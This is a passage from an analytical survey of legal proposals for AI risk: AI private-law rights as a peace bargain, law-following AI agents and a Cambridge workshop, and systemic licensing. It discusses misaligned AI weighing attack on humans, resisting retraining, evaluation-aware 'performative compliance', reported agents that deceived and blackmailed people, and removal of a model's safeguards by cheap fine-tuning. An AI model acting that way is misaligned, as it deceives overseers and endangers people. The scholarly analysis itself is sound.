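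Salib and Goldstein think humans and AIs could make ordinary bargains, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. A court could deal with a breach of such a bargain, and both sides would be richer after each exchange and could trade again the next day. They could not rely on a contract promising never to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

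In the full model, each side chooses in every round whether to trade or attack. A successful trade gives each side a payoff of 3 and lets the game continue, while an attack gives the attacker at most 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001, so a side that expects trade to last at least that long does better by continuing to trade.

The right to make contracts would be of little use by itself. If an AI could not own property, its former owner could take whatever it earned. The AI would also need the right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal's Inquisition, which singled out rich Jewish merchants because it could extort money from them by threatening them with a trial.

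Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but all the traders were human. None of them could copy themselves or do without food, and neither side was likely to become vastly more capable than the other within a few years.

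Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic leaves out discounting, the standard assumption that a future gain is worth less than a present one. They write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were necessary, but that is true only for very patient players. If each round's gain is worth a fraction d less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3 ÷ d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 percent. The players could therefore discount the future by at most about 20 percent a year with one trade a day, or about 3 percent with one a week. No number of extra rounds would persuade a less patient player. A constant risk that trade might end would have the same effect. The payoffs are invented, so these limits are not predictions, but they show how much the argument depends on a long future of profitable trade.

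The model also makes an attack less attractive than it would be in reality. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned from trade, whereas a real attacker would keep its earnings. This matters in the article's appendix, which works through a game of only three rounds. Each round of trade brings 4 and an attack brings 10, so three rounds of peace bring 12. If an attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Both sides would foresee this and attack at the start. The problem is less serious if nobody knows when the game will end, because each side then compares the gains from an attack with all the trade still to come.

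Even with rights, mutual war remains an equilibrium alongside peaceful trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. An AI that thought humans were equally likely to trade or attack would expect an average payoff of 3,000 from attacking. Trade would have to be worth more than 6,000, the value of 2,000 rounds, to be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could exploit such systems freely, so paying them instead would be an expensive and therefore believable sign of peaceful intentions.

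### Personhood for the sake of human safety

Salib and Goldstein's safety argument for AI rights requires only that an AI system respond rationally to incentives, which anyone can check by observing its behavior. Many other arguments for AI rights start from what the system might deserve, such as protection from harm if it can suffer. Salib and Goldstein think lawmakers can't rely on these arguments. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to give a being moral claims or whether it must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists have several competing theories of consciousness. A legislature that picked the wrong theory might deny protection to millions of suffering beings.

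Salib and Goldstein also think the safety argument is more likely to persuade people than an argument based on AI's own interests. People rarely make large sacrifices for other species, as factory farming shows, and the law professors in Martínez and Winter's survey wanted less legal protection for sentient AI than for any other group. Salib and Goldstein present AI rights as a way for people to protect themselves, so readers don't have to care about AI to accept the argument. Lawyers are used to this kind of reasoning from corporate law, which lets companies own property because it is useful, not because companies deserve it.

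Salib and Goldstein say they judge each right only by its effect on human safety, though they acknowledge that AI welfare may come to matter morally. They would not let AIs copy themselves freely, since AIs might soon outnumber people. They also reject a right to self-improvement, which could quickly upset the balance of power, and a general right to privacy, which could hide dangerous new abilities. Someone who thought that AIs had the moral status of people would find these limits much harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

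Salib and Goldstein argue that advocates of AI welfare should support their proposal for AI rights. An AI that can hold money and make contracts can choose what is good for it, which it may know better than we do, and the right to sue would protect it from deliberate harm. This is a reasonable argument for an alliance, but the protection would be conditional. Salib and Goldstein write that if AIs did something terrifying, people could override the AIs' rights with fewer moral qualms than they would override human rights, because the AIs' rights were granted for safety. Advocates of AI welfare, however, would want the rights to hold in that situation.

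### The draft and the published article

Salib and Goldstein strengthened their claim about misalignment between the 2024 draft and the article printed in 2026. In the draft's introduction, they apply the phrase "by default" only to "at least some" AGI systems, but in the published abstract they apply it to AGI systems in general. They are more careful in the body of the article, where they describe different goals as "quite likely" and the evidence for misalignment as "substantial".

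Salib and Goldstein strengthened this premise about misalignment between the 2024 draft and the 2026 article, but they weakened their claims about their own model. The draft says that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in a prisoner's dilemma, while the article says that they "will likely be". The draft says that rights could "avoid conflict", and the article says that they "could help to reduce catastrophic risk". The draft also says that trade "is why" interdependent countries fight less, which the article changes to "may be why".

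Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights looks more necessary if misalignment is the normal result of training, because developers would then have no safe systems to fall back on and would urgently need a plan for living with misaligned ones. If only some systems were misaligned, developers might be able to find and retrain them, and rights would be a backup for the cases they missed.

### Salib's account of the reception

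Salib himself gave this account of the workshops in his interview with Filan. Law faculties had rejected the premises of the earlier paper, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, published in a Lawfare series in 2024. The paper argues that AI systems with goals would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.

When Salib started drafting the AI rights paper in the summer of 2024, he thought it was "kind of wacky" and expected others to think so too, but that autumn Fordham's professors debated the payoffs instead. He also presented the paper to Oxford's Faculty of Business Law, which he said had had almost no contact with the Future of Humanity Institute, the university's former centre for existential risk research. If the Oxford lawyers were as willing to accept his assumptions as Fordham's professors were, their response is better evidence of a wider change, because a member of his network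 teaches at Fordham. Salib said that legal audiences in several places had mostly debated the idea on its merits, but he did not describe the Oxford discussion in detail.

Salib suspects that lawyers had noticed companies releasing more capable AI agents every few months. The two papers' different subjects could also explain some of the change. A professor of contract law has no special knowledge of whether an AI would want to improve itself, but knows a good deal about when a promise is enforceable. Law faculties could therefore argue about the new paper within their own field, whatever they thought of its premises.

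The two audiences raised different questions. AI-safety researchers asked which inputs, such as computer chips or power plants, would limit the supply of AI labour, while lawyers asked whether an AI without a stable identity could own property or keep a contract.

### Identity and copies

Salib and Goldstein leave the problem of telling AIs apart unsolved. If an AI accepted payment for a month's work and then made a thousand copies of itself, a court would have to decide which of them owes the work and which owns the money. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that copies with identical goals might coordinate so well that they would act as a single decision-maker, which would justify treating all AIs as one player in the model.

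That answer helps the model but creates a problem for the proposal, because Salib and Goldstein warn in discussing reproduction that private law rights might no longer keep humans safe if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. The AI that best fits the two-player model might therefore soon be too powerful for those rights to protect humans. A ban on unauthorized copying would help with both problems if someone could enforce it.

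Filan raised a related difficulty with training. Developers change a system gradually, so no clear moment separates a tool from a strategic reasoner that qualifies for rights. Once it qualifies, more training could change its goals, which it would have reason to prevent. Filan wondered whether a developer might have to stop training at that point, or might train a copy and ask for its consent at each step. Salib had not thought much about this, but he said lawmakers should lean toward granting rights when it is unclear whether a system qualifies. If rights ended training, however, companies would have a strong reason to argue that their systems had not yet qualified.

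### The value of human labour

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI might at first buy land or machines, but only until it had what it wanted. After that, people would have to sell their labor. They might remain better than AIs at some tasks for a long time, perhaps ones that need sensitive hands, but Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do everything more efficiently.

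Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

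Whether an AI would benefit from employing people depends on what it is short of. If it needs more chips, human labor is useful because people don't run on chips. If it needs more energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to take over the power supply and let them "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would remove such a shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

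Filan also pointed out that comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that people will earn a wage they can live on. He added that a very advanced AI might find it so tedious to explain a task to a person that it would rather do the work itself. Salib agreed that both could happen and said economists should study the question much more. He thought the proposal required only that neither side be sure trade would end.

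The argument from comparative advantage has a more basic problem. The law already prevents Alice from taking Betty's house, so her only choice is whether to hire Betty. A powerful AI would also compare the value of human work with the value of everything humans own. Salib and Goldstein recognize this when they write that cooperation must be worth more than disempowering people. Comparative advantage supports only the much weaker claim that human work has some value to the AI. The rest of the case for peace has to come from what the AI would lose by going to war.

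### Systems too strong for the law

Salib and Goldstein illustrate that loss with an example. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal, but the terms get worse for the weaker one. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would expect 76 percent from a war and would accept nothing less in peace. Humans would have to settle for between 4 and 24 percent.

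Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to bargain if it were certain to win a conflict with little loss to itself. If such a system is the first candidate for rights, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that it would have to be extraordinarily powerful, since it would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful and worked too fast for anyone to retaliate. The AI-safety researchers who expect superintelligence soon therefore think the model will apply only for a short time, but they do not reject its logic.

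Rights might even shorten that period, because an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to cooperate. Humans, who might have won an earlier war, would then be certain to lose. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. This reply depends on whether their prisoner's dilemma describes the situation accurately. If developers could keep such systems under control, or if many of the systems had no wish to attack, then giving them money and legal protection could create a new danger.

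To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose its rights if it improved itself without human oversight or bought weapons, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. The threat of a fine would work because the rights would give the AI something to lose. They would base the fine on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since it would often have done no harm yet. They also suggest ways to make war more damaging to an AI, such as an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips. That would hurt an AI badly, but people could manage with older chips.

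Salib told Filan that an AI with property could also pay damages to its victims. If it owed more than it had, the law could bar it from declaring bankruptcy and make it pay out of future earnings. The company that built the AI would still be liable for careless training, but Salib would not make the company pay for everything, because it would no longer control what the AI did.

Filan worried that the bargain could fail early if both sides expected AIs to become strong enough to take what they want. Humans would then have a reason to strike first, and the AIs would have a reason to strike before that. Salib agreed that a predictable future war would lead to war now, and said that Filan should be "medium worried". He pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources by force, but buys its coffee instead. A stronger party may therefore prefer trade, though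 American leaders also have to consider voters and allies, which a misaligned AI might not have.

### Whether humans would keep the bargain

Another objection is that law would not matter in a struggle of this kind. "Realist" scholars of international relations hold that states obey international law only when it suits them, because no world government can enforce it. In a section added after the 2024 draft, Salib and Goldstein answer that AI companies, judges and police officers, unlike states, live under domestic law and mostly follow it. A judge will not enforce an AI's contract merely because game theory supports doing so, and a company will not give an obsolete model a bank account unless the law requires it to.

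Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without any new rights, since most people honour small bargains that they would never take to court. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said that it builds on the law. He cited Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which describes communities that settle disputes by informal rules. These communities tend to be small, and their members deal with one another repeatedly, whereas an economy full of AIs would involve huge numbers of transactions between strangers.

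An AI may have little reason to trust a right that the next legislature could repeal. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose the profits of trading with AIs if they broke their promise. They compare AIs to foreign companies and immigrants, who often can't vote but whose property governments seldom tax into worthlessness, because that would drive away useful business.

Salib and Goldstein's own example from Portugal counts against their argument. The Inquisition ruined many of the country's merchants and frightened off foreign traders, and according to the historian they quote, the king and the nobles could do little to stop it. A government can destroy a profitable group when religion or fear matters more to it than money, and many people would be afraid of AI. Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights too early would be safe, because people would unite to override those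 rights if AIs did something frightening. But an AI could conclude from this that its rights would disappear as soon as another AI caused a disaster. Rights that humans can easily take back do less to persuade an AI that it doesn't need to attack.

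## Law-following AI: the Fordham article and the Cambridge workshop

Salib and Goldstein ask how people could live with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents from the start to refuse to break the law, even when a user orders them to or would profit if they did. They call these agents law-following AIs and would require them where lawbreaking is most dangerous, above all in government.

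The other two authors are Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. All the authors except Ramakrishnan work at LawAI. In the first footnote, they thank Salib, Arbel, Frazier, Kolt and Hendrycks, among others.

### Why obedience is not enough

O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. No such system existed when they wrote, and they found the agents of early 2025 brittle and unreliable. Agents have since come much closer to the definition. They acknowledge that the definition is too strict for a statute, because an agent that could do only most of this work would raise nearly the same problems. A looser definition might cover many harmless programs, so they leave the wording to later research.

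An expert agent could commit any crime that a person can commit using a computer. In one of the article's stories, set in 2028, criminals tell an agent to find people who have recently made money on cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old who has posted a screenshot of his gains. It makes fake pornography of him and threatens to send it to his family and classmates, and he hands over the 90 percent of his holdings that it demands.

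This agent is intent-aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it acts for intend. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user but has no independent regard for the law. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys the law whenever getting caught would hurt its user more than the crime would help. It could also be a better accomplice than a person, because it would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, its user could erase its memory, and it could hide a crime even from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it.

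"Law-Following AI" predicts that there will be a market for AI henchmen, agents that break the law for their users. Most people would be horrified if their agent seriously hurt someone, but many might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways for their benefit. A developer whose agent refused to do so would risk losing those customers to a competitor.

An agent could also break the law against its user's wishes, because developers don't yet know how to guarantee intent-alignment. Better alignment techniques would solve this problem for an honest user, but would help the extortionists just as much. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that agents need a second constraint, which the user cannot remove.

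### The AI warden

The extortionists gave an illegal order, but an agent can also choose an illegal way to carry out a lawful task. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison.

A state puts an AI agent in charge of a prison. One prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is disrespectful to a guard, the agent makes an example of them by forging a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't return a call until the next day, and by then the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged.

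If a human warden had done this, the prisoner could sue. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Eighth Amendment forbids officials to withhold treatment in deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs, and a federal statute, section 1983, lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Because the law on medical treatment is settled, the warden probably could not claim immunity. The state would probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

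With the AI warden, the prisoner gets nothing. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The state has agreed to cover its officials' liability, but here no official is liable. The agent deceived the medical staff, so they did not withhold the medicine deliberately. The state itself is immune, because the example assumes near-absolute immunity like Alabama's. A law-following warden would have recognized that the Constitution forbade its plan, and would have kept order by lawful means.

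Congress could close much of this gap without changing the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its lawless agents. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight, and they would come from public funds, so the officials who chose the agent would lose little. The example is therefore a better argument for preventing violations than for the claim that only law-following agents could protect prisoners.

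### From the Alignment Forum to the Constitution

O'Keefe first published the idea in 2022 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI-safety research. In the title of one post, he claimed that intent alignment combined with superintelligence would lead to lawless AI by default. In the Fordham article, the main danger is a government staffed by henchmen.

The article's second story is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, disguising the attack as the work of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have had a legal duty to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues argue more generally that a would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. If loyal AI agents replace them, that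 protection weakens even though no constitutional rule has changed.

They also show that the law is already designed to make other artificial actors obey it. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve one that keeps breaking the law. A director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company. Congress can remove and disqualify officials for serious crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares only about the penalties, with the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of people who accept legal rules as a guide to what they should do. Nobody can ensure that every official accepts the law in this way, but developers can at least try to make AI agents that behave that way.

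A lawyer can accept this argument without believing that AI might destroy humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the literature on extinction but write that their case "in no way depends" on it. They give readers who care about police abuse or presidential power a reason to want the same research as AI-safety researchers.

The American Law Institute, which drafted the Model Penal Code, posted the article's abstract on its website without assessing or endorsing the argument. The post brought the idea to the attention of practising lawyers and judges.

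One of the two remaining premises about AI is that agents will become good enough to replace officials and to work out what the law requires of them. O'Keefe and colleagues reported that GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time on the LegalBench test, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. They based the premise on how quickly models were improving, and models have continued to improve.

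The other premise is that developers cannot reliably control what their agents do. This makes law-following agents more necessary but also harder to build. If training can't guarantee that an agent will do what its user intends, it can't guarantee that the agent will follow the law either. For government use, O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing every agent before deployment and keeping out those that fail.

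O'Keefe and colleagues point out that companies and regulators were already moving toward law-following AI. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models required them to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic trained Claude on principles that discouraged illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues don't know how well the models complied. They also cite a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should consider. Winter advised on that code, so the draft may not be independent evidence that policymakers liked the idea.

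### Law and other values

A developer could constrain agents with moral principles instead, an approach that AI-safety researchers call value-alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues object that this lets a few companies impose their values on everyone else. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products.

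Their main argument for law is its legitimacy. Elected representatives make statutes, courts can strike down unconstitutional ones, and citizens can campaign to change laws they dislike. Lawyers with opposite politics also agree that constitutions, statutes and court decisions are authoritative sources of law, whereas people have no such agreed list for ethics. Legal rules are usually more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

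O'Keefe and colleagues make the argument from legitimacy about a republic, and it works best in a democracy with independent courts. An agent that obeyed a dictatorship's laws might help persecute people. Even in a democracy, much immoral conduct is legal, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be an agent's only constraint beyond its user's wishes.

They also don't want agents to obey every law. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and would worry much less about jaywalking. Somebody therefore has to choose which laws count, and that choice depends on values too. The argument from legitimacy still holds if a legislature chooses. But companies now make the choice voluntarily, so the complaint about Gemini still applies, though less strongly, because the companies are selecting from rules that legislatures and courts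 made.

An agent will also face legal questions that have no clear answer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they must apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. The agent would have to ignore any chance of winning by bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to pardon it, because winning that way would not show that its plan was legal. This method also fails for the many rules on presidents and their departments that never reach a court.

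### An actor with duties and no rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new legal category, the "legal actor", which would give AI agents duties without rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its own blade. They write that it would seem reasonable to require the knife to do so.

The law often protects those who owe few or no duties, such as young children and future generations, but it rarely imposes duties on those it doesn't protect. The only historical example O'Keefe and colleagues give is enslaved people, and they firmly reject slavery as a model. They credit Alan Rozenshtein with the related idea that people may find it hard to keep denying rights to agents that have become important in economic and social life.

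In the essay he published the same month as the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe argues against a way for courts to avoid the new category, which is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He says this comparison will stop making sense as agents become less like people. An agent might make copies of itself, delegate work to them and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury could hardly say what a human who did so would be guilty of. The comparison is also useless for laws written only for AI, since no human could break them. He adds that the new category would make it easier to grant agents rights later, without obliging anyone to do so.

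Many crimes require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires the fraudster to know that a statement is false. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this requirement for AI agents, without choosing among them. A court could presume that an agent knew whatever information its user gave it, read the reasoning it wrote out before acting, or use scientific techniques to examine its internal workings. Legislatures could also write versions of the offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element.

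### Who came to Cambridge

LawAI held the first Workshop on Law-Following AI at the University of Cambridge on 6–8 August 2025. The university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a British government agency for advanced research supported the workshop. More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related subjects attended. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues summarized the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

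The published summary of the workshop is useful evidence of how other scholars received the idea, but LawAI's role limits its value. The institute wrote the proposal, hosted the meeting and presumably chose the guests, though the summary does not explain how. At least nine of the summary's 32 authors have worked for LawAI, held one of its fellowships or help run CLAIR. But several of the proposal's critics are also among the 32, and the footnotes in the version that Lawfare published show who made which objection. The criticisms are therefore better evidence than the general verdict that participants found the topic "intellectually generative and meritorious".

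### What the participants disputed

A recurring worry, raised by Thomas Burri among others, was that treating the agent as an actor would distract from the company that built it. Mik had made a similar objection to Kolt's work. The organizers answer with a passage from the Fordham article. They argue that a developer that releases an agent has created and directed a new kind of actor, and that describing the agent this way makes the developer's responsibility clearer. The developer would have a duty to ensure that the agent follows the law.

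This reply is sound if legislatures do impose that duty, but its strength depends on the rule they choose. The article's possible rules include strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that doesn't follow the law, which would leave a company little room to blame its product. They also include a duty merely to take reasonable care, which a company might meet by showing good test results. One proposal discussed at the workshop, by Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, would hold a developer to a lower standard of care the more reasonably its AI had behaved.

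Other participants thought the proposal gave agents too few rights. Mihailis Diamantis and Claire Boine argued that a court could not fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights, such as access to a lawyer, an appeal and the defences available to a human. The organizers wrote that this "seems correct" and that future work should establish which rights agents would need, though they expected agents to need far fewer than most legal persons.

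The concession matters because the article presents duties and rights as separable. It may not defeat that position, since a developer facing a penalty for its agent's conduct would have its own lawyers and good reason to defend the agent. The agent would need separate protection mainly if its interests differed from the developer's, or if a court could penalize it directly. Salib went further at the workshop and argued for private law rights for AI. The organizers described these as a possible alternative if law-following agents do not arrive in time or do not work.

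In a session led by Inyoung Cheong, participants voted on what it means to say that someone has a state of mind. Realists look for what the person actually experiences, while interpretivists attribute whatever beliefs and intentions best explain and predict the person's behaviour. Participants split evenly between the two views for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems. This is consistent with the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, whose alternatives to examining mental states directly mostly rely on evidence that outsiders can observe. But the organizers give no vote counts, and many participants remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

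Jakob Merane raised an objection about laws that nobody expects to be enforced every time. He pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws. One of his examples was a speed camera that Zurich removed after it generated millions in fines. European data protection law would also become much harsher if machines checked every website, and legislators may never have intended some of its rules to be applied so aggressively. An agent that always obeys would have a similar effect, since it would never commit the small violations that police and regulators now overlook.

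The organizers agree that agents should probably not obey most laws perfectly, and the article had already conceded that an agent might take some legal risks. But a developer then has to decide how much lawbreaking to permit. Merane also asked whether an agent should follow a statute's exact words or its purpose, a question on which judges disagree. A human official makes such choices one case at a time, whereas an agent used by millions of people would make the same choice everywhere. The objection is weak for murder or extortion, which few people want the law to tolerate, and much stronger for minor regulations, so it supports a short list of laws for agents to follow.

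Holli Sargeant described how an agent could violate anti-discrimination law by trying to avoid helping with a crime. The agent might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

Participants also disagreed about whether society needs law-following agents when it could hold companies liable. Anat Lior thought courts could adapt the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts, and Diamantis looked to the law on corporations. Paul Weitzel argued that markets and existing law would restrain companies without new regulation. Daniel Schwarcz was more doubtful, because insurers pay many of the claims against companies. Liability then makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and he argued that cyber insurance had done little to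 improve security.

The organizers did not try to settle this dispute over private companies. They reported that few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, who may fear prison or a ruined reputation. Even Weil, who would use punitive damages against AI companies, calls liability a weak tool for influencing national governments. The workshop therefore left the case for the proposal strongest for government agents, where O'Keefe and colleagues had been most confident, and did much less to support a general requirement for private agents.

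Military agents are a difficult case even within government. Scott Sullivan's session dealt with the law of war, which mostly regulates how armies use weapons, not how engineers design them. It forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, but no formula exists for comparing the two. A weapon that applied the rule too loosely would kill civilians unnecessarily, while one that applied it too strictly might fail to fire at a lawful target and leave the soldiers who relied on it exposed. The organizers concluded that rules about design make most sense where a state could not ensure lawful conduct by controlling how its forces use the system.

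Sebastian Benthall questioned the assumption that an agent takes orders from a single user. An agent may have obligations to its user, its developer and the public at once, and he suggested that it could weigh them like a fiduciary, someone legally required to act loyally in another's interest. This might handle conflicts with more nuance than a list of prohibitions. But it would give the agent more discretion, and O'Keefe and colleagues had preferred law to ethics partly because clear rules leave less room for an agent's own judgment.

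### Compliance that lasts only as long as the test

A month after the workshop, Hernandez Delgado published a longer critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). She is an independent researcher affiliated with the European Network for AI Safety, so she is part of the AI-safety movement but outside LawAI. She thinks the legal part of the proposal is feasible but the technical part has serious problems.

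She explains that Spanish law already recognizes entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of flat owners in a building. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets, and can be sued or fined in their own names. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. If lawmakers treated an AI agent as an entity of this kind, a regulator could approve it before use and take fines from money or computing time set aside for the purpose. Major retraining could require new approval.

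Her examples show that a legal system can impose duties on something that isn't a person, but they also support Diamantis and Boine. These funds hold assets and can take part in court proceedings in their own names, so they have at least some of the protections that the "legal actor" lacks. They also act only through human managers, whom a regulator can question and punish, while O'Keefe and colleagues want a new category because an AI agent acts by itself.

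Hernandez Delgado's first technical objection is a dilemma. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law might find loopholes that defeat the law's purpose. An agent trained to follow its spirit would have to understand what the rule is for, and she thinks this requires the moral judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. The dilemma is real for vague or badly written rules, but less serious for the core crimes O'Keefe and colleagues list, where wording and purpose seldom diverge. An agent that predicts a court's decision could also rely on judges' views of a statute's purpose instead of forming its own.

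Her second objection, which is harder to answer, concerns the claim by O'Keefe and colleagues that the law is an especially tractable target for alignment. She finds no technical reason in the article why training an agent to obey the law should be easier than training it to respect any other constraint. She cites experiments in which AI models recognized that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In other experiments, by Anthropic, agents that nobody had told to misbehave deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit instructions not to. She calls the resulting danger "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while someone is checking and breaks it once supervision weakens.

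This threatens pre-deployment testing, the safeguard O'Keefe and colleagues rely on most for government agents. They argue against depending on lawsuits partly because a deceptive agent's crimes would be hard to detect afterwards. But the same agent could also deceive its examiners before deployment, and a certificate might then make officials trust it too much.

Hernandez Delgado would keep the tests but design them to catch agents that obey the law only in some settings. She would also train agents to treat lawful conduct as part of their own identity, monitor them after deployment and restrict what they can do. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a similar form of monitoring, in which trusted AI systems watch untrusted ones, but they offer it mainly as a reason for governments to adopt AI agents. If regulators combined continuous monitoring with the initial test, an agent would have to keep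 obeying the law to remain in use. Regulators would still need a monitor they could trust, and if that monitor were another AI agent, someone would have to establish that its own good behaviour was not feigned.

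## The dispute over regulating uncertain catastrophic risks

A government needs legal authority to test and monitor AI agents. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that this authority should cover AI as a technology, from the design stage onward, as well as particular uses such as hiring or lending. Arbel helps run CLAIR, Matthew Tokson teaches law at the University of Utah, and Albert Lin teaches at the University of California, Davis. Critics of such proposals object that nobody can measure the worst risks, that existing law is good enough, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, or that the premises about AI are weak.

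### The case for systemic regulation

Arbel, Tokson and Lin begin with an experiment on a language model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, with safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but they worry more about how cheaply someone could remove a developer's safeguards.

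They list discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy as harms that AI already causes. Later harms could include mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, help for terrorists and totalitarian governments, and damage to democracy. Misalignment makes all these harms harder to control and, in the worst case, could lead to human extinction. They stress the effects on society. For example, when a criminal clones someone's voice to rob one victim, everyone else has reason to doubt a call from a relative.

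They give four reasons why separate laws for separate uses would not be enough. Some risks arise wherever the technology is used. For example, a system that learns from past hiring decisions will repeat past discrimination. There are also so many risks that a legislature trying to pass a law for each would leave gaps. Developers lose control of a model once people can download it, and people downloaded one popular language model 38 million times in February 2024. Finally, new abilities often surprise even the developers, so a statute that listed known dangers would miss some.

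The point about downloads is the most persuasive, because a regulator can't find everyone who has a copy of a model. Discrimination is a weaker example. A regulator can usually find an employer that uses a biased hiring program, and the law could require the employer to check the results. The case for controlling AI before release is therefore strongest for general-purpose models that could help a stranger cause serious harm.

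The main remedy is a licence, which a company would need before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new context. The regulator could ask for evidence about safety, accuracy, discrimination and plans for a disaster, and could review the system's design, goals, training and testing. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the reward in a training run. The model learned to produce whatever people had rated worst, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident.

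They would also restrict or ban especially risky work, such as AI that rewrites its own code, and limit the release of powerful models for anyone to download. Lawsuits would serve as an early warning, because an injured person can often get a court to act before a legislature does. They suggest that international control start with public registers of AI developers, similar to the register of genetically modified organisms that countries set up under a 2000 treaty. Shared technical assessments, voluntary standards and eventually treaties could follow.

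Arbel and colleagues' licensing proposal is hard to assess because it sets out principles instead of a draft law. They quote a federal statute that defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition would cover a spam filter. If every new use of every such system needed a licence, a shop would have to apply before it let a chatbot handle returns. They say the requirements would depend on the system, but a legislature would still have to decide which systems needed a licence.

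### Probabilities that nobody can check

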